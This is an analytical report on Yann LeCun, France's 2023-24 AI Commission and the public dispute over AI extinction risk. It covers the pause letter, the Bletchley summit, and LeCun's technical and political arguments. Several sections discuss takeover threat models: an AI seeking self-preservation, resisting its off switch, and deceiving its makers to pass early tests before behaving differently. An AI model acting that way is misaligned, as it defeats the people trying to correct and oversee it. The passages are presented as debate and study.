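# Yann LeCun, France's national AI commission and its treatment of existential risk

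## The dispute over extinction risk in 2023 and France's place in it

In September 2023 the French government set up an Artificial Intelligence Commission of fifteen experts and asked it how France could take a leading place in AI. The commission delivered its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), to President Emmanuel Macron on 13 March 2024. One of its members was Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta and a leading sceptic of the idea that AI could drive humanity to extinction. In February 2025 France hosted the third in a series of international summits on AI. The British government had started the series to deal with the dangers of the most advanced systems, but France focused mainly on innovation and a broader range of risks. Did the commission, with LeCun as a member, influence France's approach as host?

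The Commission may have influenced the summit, since its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, went on to organise the event. But France had views about AI well before the Commission first met, and those views might have led to much the same summit even without the Commission.

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as mass casualties, that may fall short of extinction. The difference matters in diplomacy because a government can sign a warning about catastrophe without accepting that the human species is in danger. The Commission uses "systemic risk" to mean a risk to society as a whole, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or the disruption of the labour market. It uses the category loosely and also discussed existential threats under that heading.

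A general-purpose model, or foundation model, is trained on broad data and can serve many different tasks. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are examples. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most people in the 2023 dispute called such models "open source", although strictly that term requires more than downloadable weights. Open release matters to the argument about extreme risk because a developer cannot recall weights that others have already copied.

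### The pause letter and the extinction statement

In the spring of 2023, two public appeals brought the risk of human extinction from AI into the news. They are easy to confuse but asked for very different things.

The earlier one, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is an open letter dated 22 March from a non-profit that works on threats to human existence. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. Meanwhile, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, to make compliant systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".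 The signatories also asked lawmakers for measures including dedicated regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

The letter cited propaganda and the automation of jobs alongside the loss of control over civilisation, but did not use the word "extinction". The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed, as his institute, Mila, confirmed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The signature count on the Future of Life Institute's page has since reached 31,810.

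Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement on extinction risk. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no pause, law or institution. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wanted to open up discussion and let experts who took the most severe risks seriously see how many others did too.

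That made it far easier to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign without halting any training runs, and all three did. So did Bengio, Russell and Mostaque, who had signed the pause letter, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month. The Los Angeles Times (2023) counted hundreds of business leaders and academics among the signatories. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, listed executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and added that "leaders from Meta have not signed". French science had at least one signatory in Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007 and works at the national research centre CNRS and the university in Grenoble.

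The Commission itself confused the extinction statement with the pause letter. Its chapter on whether people should fear AI described a declaration from spring 2023 by sixty experts and celebrities, who wanted preventing human extinction to rank with preventing pandemics and nuclear conflict. This is the extinction statement, but the footnote gives the title and date of the pause letter. The Commission also wrote that the signatories feared extinction through "out-of-control AI", although the one-sentence statement from May specifies no mechanism. The mistake is small, but it occurs in the only place where the Commission introduced the opposing view, and readers who followed the footnote would have found a demand for a moratorium instead of a statement of priorities.

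### LeCun and the break with Hinton and Bengio

LeCun's career made him hard to dismiss as an outsider to the field. He trained as an engineer in Paris, received his doctorate in computer science from Université Pierre et Marie Curie in 1987, and then went to Toronto to work under Hinton. In 1988 he joined Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, where Bengio became a colleague in the early 1990s. He moved to New York University in 2003 and to Facebook in 2013, according to Dartmouth's biographical page *Yann LeCun*. He founded and ran the AI research laboratory at Facebook, later renamed Meta, and became chief AI scientist in 2018.

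LeCun's reputation rests on his work on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple computing units joined by weighted connections. They learn by adjusting the weights in response to examples. LeCun developed the convolutional network, which scans an image for the same small patterns wherever they occur, and in the late 1980s he was the first to train one on pictures of handwritten digits. The design became an industry standard in computer vision. He also worked on backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and so how to correct it. According to the Association for Computing Machinery (2019), he, Hinton and Bengio were among a small group still committed to neural networks by the early 2000s. The later success of the approach brought them the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the press began calling them the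 "godfathers" of AI.

Hinton and Bengio signed the May statement on extinction risk. LeCun did not, and by mid-June Fortune (2023) was presenting him as the AI godfather who disagreed. The dispute sharpened at the end of October, on the weekend before the British summit, when LeCun accused some of the most prominent AI company founders of "fear-mongering" in order to control the technology. He feared that governments would respond with rules that left AI in the hands of a few companies. He wrote to Hinton that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open research and open models, as reported in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023).

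Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, sided with LeCun and went further, accusing large technology companies of lying about the risks. Hinton replied, in a post quoted by Business Insider, that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. This is a fair answer to the charge of commercial motive, at least for him. LeCun was more careful than Ng and told his followers that he thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried but wrong. He also said that at least one big company was releasing its models openly and not lying about existential risk. VentureBeat explained that he meant his employer, Meta, which had its own commercial interest in how governments treated open models.

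Bengio objected instead to LeCun's certainty. "He doesn't know — nobody knows," he told Business Insider on 2 November, and he called it dangerous to rule the threat out without strong evidence. By his account, the two agreed that machines might plausibly reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades, and disagreed mainly about who carried the burden of proof while nobody could be sure. Bengio also took seriously LeCun's worry about power concentrating in a handful of companies, but ranked it second, behind existential risk. The three remained friends, and LeCun posted a photograph of them together to show it.

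### The Bletchley summit

The AI Safety Summit met on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. About 150 people attended, including ministers, company heads and academics. The European Union and 28 countries, including France, China and the United States, agreed on a joint text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

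The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models, and some narrower systems, that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. The governments saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also mentioned problems of control, where a system does something other than what people intend. The text doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential". It was an agreement about catastrophic risk, as defined above, and a government could sign it while thinking the talk of extinction overblown. The signatories also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation and accepted that countries might classify risks differently depending on their circumstances.

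The practical results went further than the wording. Several countries and companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release, and Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do such work. The British government also commissioned a scientific report on frontier AI and appointed Bengio as its chair, which gave one side of the dispute among the Turing laureates an official role in later summits. Participants reached no conclusion on open models. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some saw particular safety risks in them, while others stressed innovation and transparency.

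### The French line, and how France became a host

French AI policy was by then about five years old. Cédric Villani, a mathematician who was then a member of parliament, wrote a report for the government in 2018. The state then funded AI through its "investments for the future" programme and later through France 2030, a national investment plan. The Commission credited this effort with new specialised degrees, stronger public research and help for private innovation, but judged that France and Europe were still well behind the United States. France also co-founded the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental forum, in 2020.

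Macron had promoted openness in AI since at least 2018, according to *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (Pouget, 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. In Pouget's account, the motive was largely sovereignty. Open development looked like a way to escape dependence on a few American companies, and France had a promising start-up, Mistral, whose strategy relied heavily on open models. The French state had reached a position close to LeCun's years before he joined the Commission.

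According to Pouget, France signed the international declarations on the grave threats that AI may pose, including Bletchley's, while playing those threats down. His strongest example is the European Union's AI Act, which France "almost sank" when it tried to weaken new restrictions on powerful systems. He wrote the essay in July 2024, after the Commission had reported, and relies on the Commission's text to explain French thinking. The essay is therefore better evidence for the general direction of French policy than for what the French delegation argued at Bletchley in November 2023.

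On the summit's first morning, Britain's technology minister, Michelle Donelan, said in her opening remarks that South Korea would host the next summit in six months and France another in a year, according to The Korea Times' *Korea, France to host next two AI Safety Summits* (2023). *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, described the Korean event as a small, mostly virtual check on progress that would feed into a French summit in the autumn of 2024. The French summit was later postponed to February 2025.

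According to the UK government, participants at Bletchley raised several more ambitious ideas and agreed to return to them at the summits in Korea and France. One was to make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. Another was to presume that models, at least those above certain capability thresholds, were dangerous until their developers had shown them to be safe.

Donelan spoke six weeks after the French government gave the Commission its mandate and more than four months before the Commission reported, so the report cannot be why France was chosen to host the summit. It could still affect what France did with the summit, particularly whether those unfinished questions stayed on the agenda.

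## LeCun's arguments against extinction risk, 2023 to early 2024

LeCun defended his view in debates, lectures, interviews and a Senate hearing, both before and during the Commission's work. These public statements document his views well, but they do not show what he told his fellow members.

The most direct confrontation took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, when four scientists debated whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who had helped lead the campaign for a pause, argued that it does. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Audience support for the motion fell from about 67% to 64%, a change too small to mean much, especially as the voting system failed and people had to vote by email. Von Wendt (2023),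 a self-declared partisan of Bengio's side, reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that LeCun put the risk about as low as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity.

LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, once researchers had found some missing pieces, though Mitchell doubted it. LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence in every domain and that people should welcome this. He therefore needed to explain why such machines would stay under human control.

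### World models and planning

LeCun argued in part that there was plenty of time, because the systems that alarmed Hinton and Bengio lacked most of what makes an animal intelligent. A large language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, adds it to the text and then predicts the one after that. LeCun calls this "autoregressive" generation. In a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he listed four abilities that intelligent creatures have and language models lack or barely have: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning.

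He most wanted to add a world model, an internal picture of a situation that lets a system predict what will happen next, including the effects of actions it might take. He doubted that text alone could provide one, and he supported this by comparing the data a language model and a child take in. A language model of the time learned from about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second, or about a million billion bytes over that time. By this count, the child has taken in some 50 times more data than the model, nearly all of it without language.

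Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more useful knowledge than a byte of vision. This is a good objection, since most of what the eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier. LeCun replied that much of what people know about objects and forces never gets written down, because everyone already knows it. He often pointed out that a 10-year-old can learn to clear a table on the first try and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours, while no robot could do either.

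LeCun illustrated planning with a trip from his New York office to Paris. A traveller divides the trip into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then divides the first part into going down to the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to the muscle movements needed to stand up. He accepted that a language model could produce the upper levels of such a plan if its training had included similar plans. He denied that it could plan for situations unlike any in its training, and he said that nobody knew how to train a machine to find the right levels by itself.

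Bengio agreed with much of this. In an interview recorded by The Hub, a Canadian news site, before the Toronto debate, he said that GPT-4 was not dangerous by itself and that current systems lacked deliberate reasoning. But he disagreed about what followed. In his view, recent progress had come mostly from more computing power and data, and the many groups working on the missing ingredients might need a few years or several decades. Even 20 years would worry him, given how slowly governments had acted on climate change. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) that he, Hinton and LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would reach broad human-level competence. The limits of the 2023 models are a reason to expect some delay, but they don't show whether the machines that overcome them will be safe.

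LeCun also conceded to The Hub that autoregressive language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would remain so if scaling them up somehow produced human-level intelligence. He wasn't worried because he didn't believe it would, so his view of the risk depended on his technical forecast. He bet that such models would disappear within five years, replaced by systems that could reason and plan and were easier to control.

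### The argument from accumulating errors

LeCun had a mathematical reason for thinking language models would hit a wall. In slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) declared them "doomed", and he used the same slide at Harvard the following March. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

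P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun wrote that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign. He did accept that training could reduce e. In posts reproduced on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he said that this would mitigate the problem but never remove it.

If the error rate is 1% per token, a 100-token answer, about a paragraph, has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance falls to about 0.004%. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% only delays the decline, since a 1,000-token answer then has about a 37% chance of being correct.

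The calculation is correct, but it may not describe a real language model. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. The paper proposes comparing the formula with a model in which a system that has made an error has some chance of recovering at each step. The last column below applies that idea with a 10% chance of recovery per token, a figure I chose for illustration.

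| Length in tokens | 1% error rate, no recovery | 0.1% error rate, no recovery | 1% error rate, 10% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 91% |

With recovery, the chance of being on track at the end levels off at about 91% as the answer gets longer. For most purposes this matters, rather than the chance of never making a mistake, just as a programmer who introduces a bug and later fixes it has still written a working program.

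It also matters whether errors at different tokens are independent. Most tokens in a mathematical proof follow almost automatically from a few decisions. If a 1,000-token proof depends on ten decisions, each with a 1% risk of error, and the rest is routine, the proof will be correct about 90% of the time.

LeCun might answer that he defined e as the chance of leaving the set of correct answers for good, so a mistake the model later corrects doesn't count. That defends the formula but makes it much less alarming, because errors the model never corrects could be far rarer than ordinary mistakes, and nobody can infer their rate from how often a chatbot gets something wrong.

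LeCun acknowledged the weak point in his argument, the assumption that errors are independent. He called it "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, and his slides for a seminar at New York University included it in brackets, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Fridman asked whether training on mostly true text might pull a model back towards the truth, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) considered a completely reasonable rebuttal in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. LeCun said no, because developers can train a model on the questions people usually ask, perhaps 80% of them, but there are so many possible prompts that someone can always find one that makes it produce nonsense. This differs from his argument about independent errors because it concerns unfamiliar questions, and it could be true even if long answers were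 no less reliable than short ones.

### What the task horizons of 2026 show

By 2026 there was some evidence about how well AI systems do long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long skilled people take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gave at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

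METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest result is best read as a lower bound. In March 2026 it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the January figure for GPT-5 may be somewhat high. A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, not to how long the model can run unattended, and by definition the model fails half of those tasks.

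Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are doomed. Suppose a long task takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning and code. To succeed half the time, a model that couldn't recover from mistakes would have to make a fatal one only about once every 144,000 tokens. Either fatal errors have become extremely rare, or models are catching and fixing their mistakes. METR's results don't show which, although recovery seems the more natural explanation, since models in these tests can run their programs and see what fails.

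LeCun could reply that a model with tools, trained to reason at length and check its work, is already the major redesign he was asking for. This reply has some merit. Miranda argues that the useful comparison may be between autoregressive models with and without something to check their output, and a system that depends on running its code is more than the text predictor on LeCun's slide. But developers built these systems on language models, which he had advised people interested in human-level AI to abandon. His five-year bet remains open until June 2028. The parts of his argument about physical understanding are also largely unaffected, because METR doesn't test models on physical tasks such as clearing a dinner table.

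An AI system that does long tasks well can pursue an assigned goal over many steps. This weakens one reason for thinking the question of extinction risk could wait, so LeCun's case depends more heavily on his claims about how capable machines would behave. Success at long tasks does not establish that AI could cause human extinction, because it does not show that a system would form a harmful goal of its own, resist correction, or be able to overcome people trying to stop it.

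### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

LeCun thought that people who feared an AI takeover were attributing a human instinct to machines. In his interview with The Hub, he said that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species with hierarchies, like baboons and chimpanzees. He said orangutans are also intelligent but have no desire to dominate anyone. He added that the people who want to lead are generally not the cleverest, and cited international politics as evidence. He expected engineers to build machines to be subservient, with no desire to dominate.

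This is a fair response to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings ambition, but Bengio's argument does not require a machine to want power for its own sake. In the same series of interviews, he said that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, because an agent has to survive long enough to achieve it. Surviving and succeeding may also require control over its surroundings, including people, so the machine might try to please or deceive them to finish what they had asked it to do. Philosophers call such aims instrumental goals because an agent pursues them to achieve something else, as when an orangutan with no interest in status defends its food.

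Tegmark similarly argued that harm does not require hostility. He said that humans drove species extinct as a by-product of cutting down rainforest for money.

The instrumental argument shows that power would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, but not that a particular machine would seek it. A commenter under von Wendt's account of the debate accepted that a highly intelligent system could in principle have almost any goal, but considered this very weak evidence of danger because engineers might find it fairly easy in practice to give such systems acceptable goals. That is close to LeCun's position. The disagreement is therefore about how reliably people can give a machine the goals they intend. Bengio thought the record was poor, citing economics and more than a decade of work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score. In both fields,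 what people write down tends to differ from what they mean, and a more capable system can exploit that difference more.

### Turbojets and second chances

LeCun told The Hub that asking how to make human-level AI safe before anyone had invented it was like asking how to make turbojets safe in 1930. Engineers later worked hard to make jets reliable, and people now fly without thinking much about it. He expected AI to develop in the same way, through difficult engineering and gradual improvement. He accepted that there would be casualties along the way. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him as saying that getting it slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and aeroplanes had.

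The aircraft analogy works as long as someone is left to learn from the accident. When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the wreckage, find the fault and ground the other aircraft. If people permanently lost control of a machine more powerful than they are, they might not be able to do any of this. Describing his research to the US Senate in July 2023, Stuart Russell asked how humans could "maintain power, forever" over entities that would eventually become more powerful than them (Russell 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). An aircraft manufacturer can recover from a few early failures, but maintaining power forever would require avoiding even one permanent loss of control.

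LeCun's best answer was that there would be no single moment at which everything was at stake. He said it was science fiction to imagine that someone would one day switch on a machine that leaps beyond human intelligence. He expected researchers to start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in closed environments where they could switch them off, and make them smarter step by step. If researchers couldn't make such systems safe, they wouldn't build them, just as engineers gave up on the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that people seriously considered in the 1950s.

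The gradual approach would help a great deal if failures in weak systems gave warning of failures in strong ones. They might not if a machine learns to please or fool its makers, as in Bengio's example. Such a system could pass every early test and behave differently once it had more freedom. Bengio also relayed Hinton's argument that digital machines can share what they learn far faster than people can, so a new ability might spread quickly.

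LeCun was confident that people would stop in time, a claim about institutions as much as engineering. He saw no incentive to build dangerous machines, because nobody would want them. Tegmark thought commercial pressure had already led developers to ignore warnings, such as those against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code. People do buy dangerous products when the benefits come first and the harm falls on someone else, so LeCun's appeal to consumer demand was not enough to support this part of his case.

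### Objective-driven AI

LeCun presented his technical proposal, which he called objective-driven AI, as an answer to both the limits of language models and the problem of control. Developers usually make a language model safer by training it further on examples of good behaviour, but LeCun thought this would always leave gaps. He wanted safety to be part of how a machine chooses its actions.

In the design LeCun described at Harvard, a perception module first forms a simplified picture of the current state of the world. The machine then uses its world model to predict the state that each action in a possible sequence would lead to. A "task objective" measures how far the final state is from the goal. "Guardrail objectives", which the machine can't change, penalize unsafe states at every step. Before acting, the machine searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes the total of these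 objectives.

In symbols, if s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, T is the cost of falling short of the task and G is the guardrail cost, the machine chooses the actions that minimise

T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

When a household robot is asked to clear the table, a plan that gets the dishes into the kitchen quickly scores well on T, the task objective. If the plan involves swinging a knife past a child, G, the guardrail cost, rises sharply and the robot looks for another plan. LeCun noted that this is identical to model predictive control, an established engineering method. Because the world is uncertain, the robot could also plan for the worst case instead of the average one. He wanted guardrails at every level of a plan, from the choice of route down to individual movements.

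This has an advantage over training alone because the guardrails apply to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations that never came up in training. It therefore directly addresses the problem LeCun saw with unfamiliar prompts.

But an objective-driven system also has the features that worried Bengio: explicit goals, a model of the consequences of its actions, and a procedure for finding the most effective plan. If its world model includes its own off switch, it can predict that being switched off would leave the table uncleared. A designer could add a guardrail against interfering with the switch, but would then have to define interference and decide, for example, whether it includes persuading the owner to leave the room. Someone has to write each guardrail, and can get it wrong in the same way as any other objective. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun said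 that how well a machine's morality matched human values would depend on how people defined its goals and guardrails.

The guardrails also depend on the accuracy of the machine's world model, because they apply to the states it predicts. A harm it fails to predict incurs no penalty. And because the guardrails are penalties added to the task objective, a large enough gain on the task could outweigh a small breach, unless the designer sets the penalty for any breach extremely high. With penalties that high, the machine might often take no action at all.

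The design may still work, but LeCun didn't claim to have shown that it would. When The Hub asked which of his opponents' arguments gave him pause, he said that he had thought a lot about designing AI for safety and had come up with a potential solution. "So we don't know if it works," he said, because nobody had built it. A few sentences later he said that he had a solution and so wasn't worried. An untested design is a good reason to fund research, but a much weaker reason to rate the risk of extinction as low as that of an asteroid strike.

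### The danger of a few companies

LeCun's political argument depended less on predictions about future machines. He expected AI assistants to become the main way people get information, and he thought that whoever controlled them would have great influence over culture and democracy. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he called the concentration of power through proprietary AI systems "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thought that people who wanted to keep AI locked away for safety would help bring about that concentration.

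This fear lay behind his clash with Hinton and Bengio in the autumn of 2023. In a post addressed to them and Russell, he accused Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, among others, of lobbying for rules that would favour their own companies. According to The Decoder, he said the prospect of a handful of American and Chinese companies in control was what kept him up at night. He supported rules for products but objected to rules for research and development, which he thought implied that scientists were incompetent, reckless or evil. He also signed an open letter to President Joe Biden in defence of open models.

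Bengio also worried about the opposite danger, that anyone could easily get very powerful AI systems. He told The Hub that some people would then almost certainly instruct them, intentionally or not, in ways that could lead to major catastrophes. LeCun replied that the good people were more numerous and better funded, and would have more powerful AI. He gave the example of social media companies, which use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. Those companies can miss some posts and still do a useful job. Defence against an engineered pathogen may tolerate far fewer failures, and having more defenders would not help if the attack spread before they could respond.

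LeCun was more moderate when he testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee on 19 September 2023. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) does not mention extinction. In it, he said that companies should build AI responsibly, that governments should agree on common standards, and that not every model "can or should be open sourced". He argued that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses and gives smaller firms access to technology they could not afford to build.

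The senators and the other witnesses were not entirely convinced. According to the official transcript of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2024), the chairman, Mark Warner, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of the early social media companies, which had put off guardrails and never really returned to them. LeCun replied that AI models were becoming basic infrastructure, like the software behind the internet, where open systems had won because they were safer and easier to adapt. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepted this for basic infrastructure but doubted that it applied to specific powerful models. He preferred OpenAI's approach, in which outsiders use a model through the company's own service, so the company can set rules and shut out particular users. This approach allows the company to stop misuse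 but gives up some of LeCun's protection against concentrated power, and neither man had a way to get both in full.

LeCun also told the senators that open models would help American companies stay ahead of their competitors and adversaries. That same month he joined the Commission in France, where open models appealed partly because they would reduce dependence on American companies. He could make the case for openness in both capitals because it did not depend on settling who would benefit most. Members of the Commission could also agree with him about open models without settling the question of extinction or sharing his confidence that machines would remain under control.

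## How the Commission was formed and who sat on it, September 2023 to March 2024

On 28 August 2023, Élisabeth Borne, then France's prime minister, promised a committee on generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content. She made the promise at the annual gathering of MEDEF, the country's main employers' federation. She launched the committee on 19 September, the same day LeCun testified to the US Senate's intelligence committee. By the time it reported, it had dropped "generative" from its name and become the Artificial Intelligence Commission.

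### A mandate about growth and sovereignty

The prime minister's office announced the committee's task in a press release, *La Première ministre, Élisabeth Borne, a installé le premier comité de l'intelligence* (Hôtel de Matignon, 2023). Members had six months to make concrete proposals for adapting the national AI strategy. The government named three needs: more training, investment to help French innovation compete abroad, and rules suited to each sector to prevent abuses. It said AI raised questions about ethics, the economy, productivity, work, the organisation of companies, and industrial and digital sovereignty. The Ministère de la Culture (2023) announced the committee in similar terms but wrote of industrial and cultural sovereignty.

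Philippe Aghion, a co-chair and an economist who studies innovation, said the committee would look at jobs, growth and inequality, and at how to close the gap with American and Chinese investment. His co-chair, Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, one of France's most selective colleges, stressed the variety of the members' backgrounds. Neither the co-chairs nor the government mentioned the risk of losing control of AI.

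The French Artificial Intelligence Commission later said its mandate was to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution", with proposals based on a long-term, global and objective vision. Members could have read "long-term" and "global" as an invitation to study extinction risk, but nothing else in the brief pointed them towards it. A group with six months to help France catch up would probably have spent most of its time on money, computers and skills, whoever its members were. The mandate alone could therefore explain why the report gave extinction risk so little space, which is a reason to be cautious about attributing this to LeCun's influence.

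### The fifteen members

The table lists the members' posts as the government gave them in September 2023 and briefly explains the bodies that readers are unlikely to know.

| Member | Post |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist specialising in innovation |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | President of the Conseil national du numérique, which advises the government on digital policy |
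| Joëlle Barral | Scientific director at Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor and member of the culture ministry's advisory council on copyright |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Co-chair of the OECD's group of AI experts; digital trust officer at Decathlon, a sports retailer |
| Bernard Charlès | Chief executive of Dassault Systèmes, a design software company |
| Luc Julia | Expert in generative AI |
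| Yann LeCun | Vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Founder of Mistral |
| Cédric O | Consultant and former secretary of state for digital affairs |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of PRAIRIE, a Paris institute for AI research |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | National secretary of CFDT Cadres, a trade union for managers and professionals, responsible for Europe, digital affairs, AI and whistleblowers |
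| Martin Tisné | Co-founder of the Open Government Partnership, which promotes transparency in government |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Computer science researcher |

Varoquaux (2024) counted eight technology executives, four academics and three people from civil society in *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance*, a set of slides for a conference in Shanghai. He did not say who belonged in which group, and the official list does not clearly show eight executives. Barral, Boujemaa, Charlès, LeCun and Mensch had company posts, and O had a consultancy, which makes six. Julia is a seventh, since he was Renault's chief scientific officer, although the government introduced him only as an expert. The eighth is presumably either Babinet, an entrepreneur, or Bouverot, who had run the mobile phone industry's trade association.

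Business was strongly represented, but a company that sells design software has different interests from one that trains large language models. Only Google, Meta and Mistral were developing such models on a scale that mattered to the dispute over extreme risk. Three of the Commission's fifteen members worked for them. O belongs in the same group because he advised Mistral and held shares in it, which the government's list left out. Mistral, which was less than a year old, therefore had links to two members.

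### Hearings, plenaries and a "majority consensus"

Bouverot told a parliamentary hearing on 26 March 2024 that the members met every Friday at the Collège de France in Paris (official record in OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). OPECST is the office that assesses science and technology for both houses of the French parliament. Fifteen rapporteurs also attended these plenary meetings. Rapporteurs usually do much of the research and drafting in French official commissions, so at least thirty people had some opportunity to shape the text.

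The French Artificial Intelligence Commission reported holding 23 plenary meetings and 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and receiving 200 unsolicited approaches. About 7,000 people also contributed through Agora, a government app for consulting citizens. Bouverot gave parliament a figure of more than 600 people, rather than 600 hearings.

Either way, the Commission averaged about 24 hearings a week over the roughly 25 weeks between its installation and the submission of its report. Its fifteen members had other jobs and can't all have attended every hearing. They must have divided the work, with each member hearing only some of the evidence and relying on colleagues and rapporteurs for the rest. A member who already knows a subject well can then strongly influence how the others understand it. LeCun knew the argument about extinction risk very well, having spent much of 2023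 debating it.

It doesn't follow that he used the opportunity. The Commission wrote that its members and rapporteurs served in a personal capacity and were chosen for their expertise. The members gave the report their "general approval", and its recommendations represented a "majority consensus". The second phrase is odd, because a consensus normally means that nobody objects strongly enough to block a decision, while a majority implies that somebody objected, or at least could have. The eight executives in Varoquaux's count were a majority of the fifteen members, so they could in theory have carried a recommendation by themselves. But there is no evidence that they acted as a bloc, or that the Commission settled disagreements by voting.

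The wording allows for dissent but does not identify any. Salis-Madinier, for example, might have disliked the report's treatment of risk but accepted the report as a whole because it made consultation with workers central to the use of AI. Bensamoun might have cared most about copyright. We can infer very little from their approval of the whole report about what either thought of the risk of extinction.

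For the same reason, nobody can attribute any sentence of the report to LeCun. A passage that resembles his public arguments could have come from him, a colleague who agreed with him, a witness, or a rapporteur who had read his interviews. If a passage contradicts him, he may have opposed it or accepted it as a compromise. Drafts, minutes or detailed recollections from several members could narrow this down. Aghion mentioned LeCun once at the parliamentary hearing, but only as an example of French talent that had gone to work elsewhere.

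### What other members thought about extreme risk

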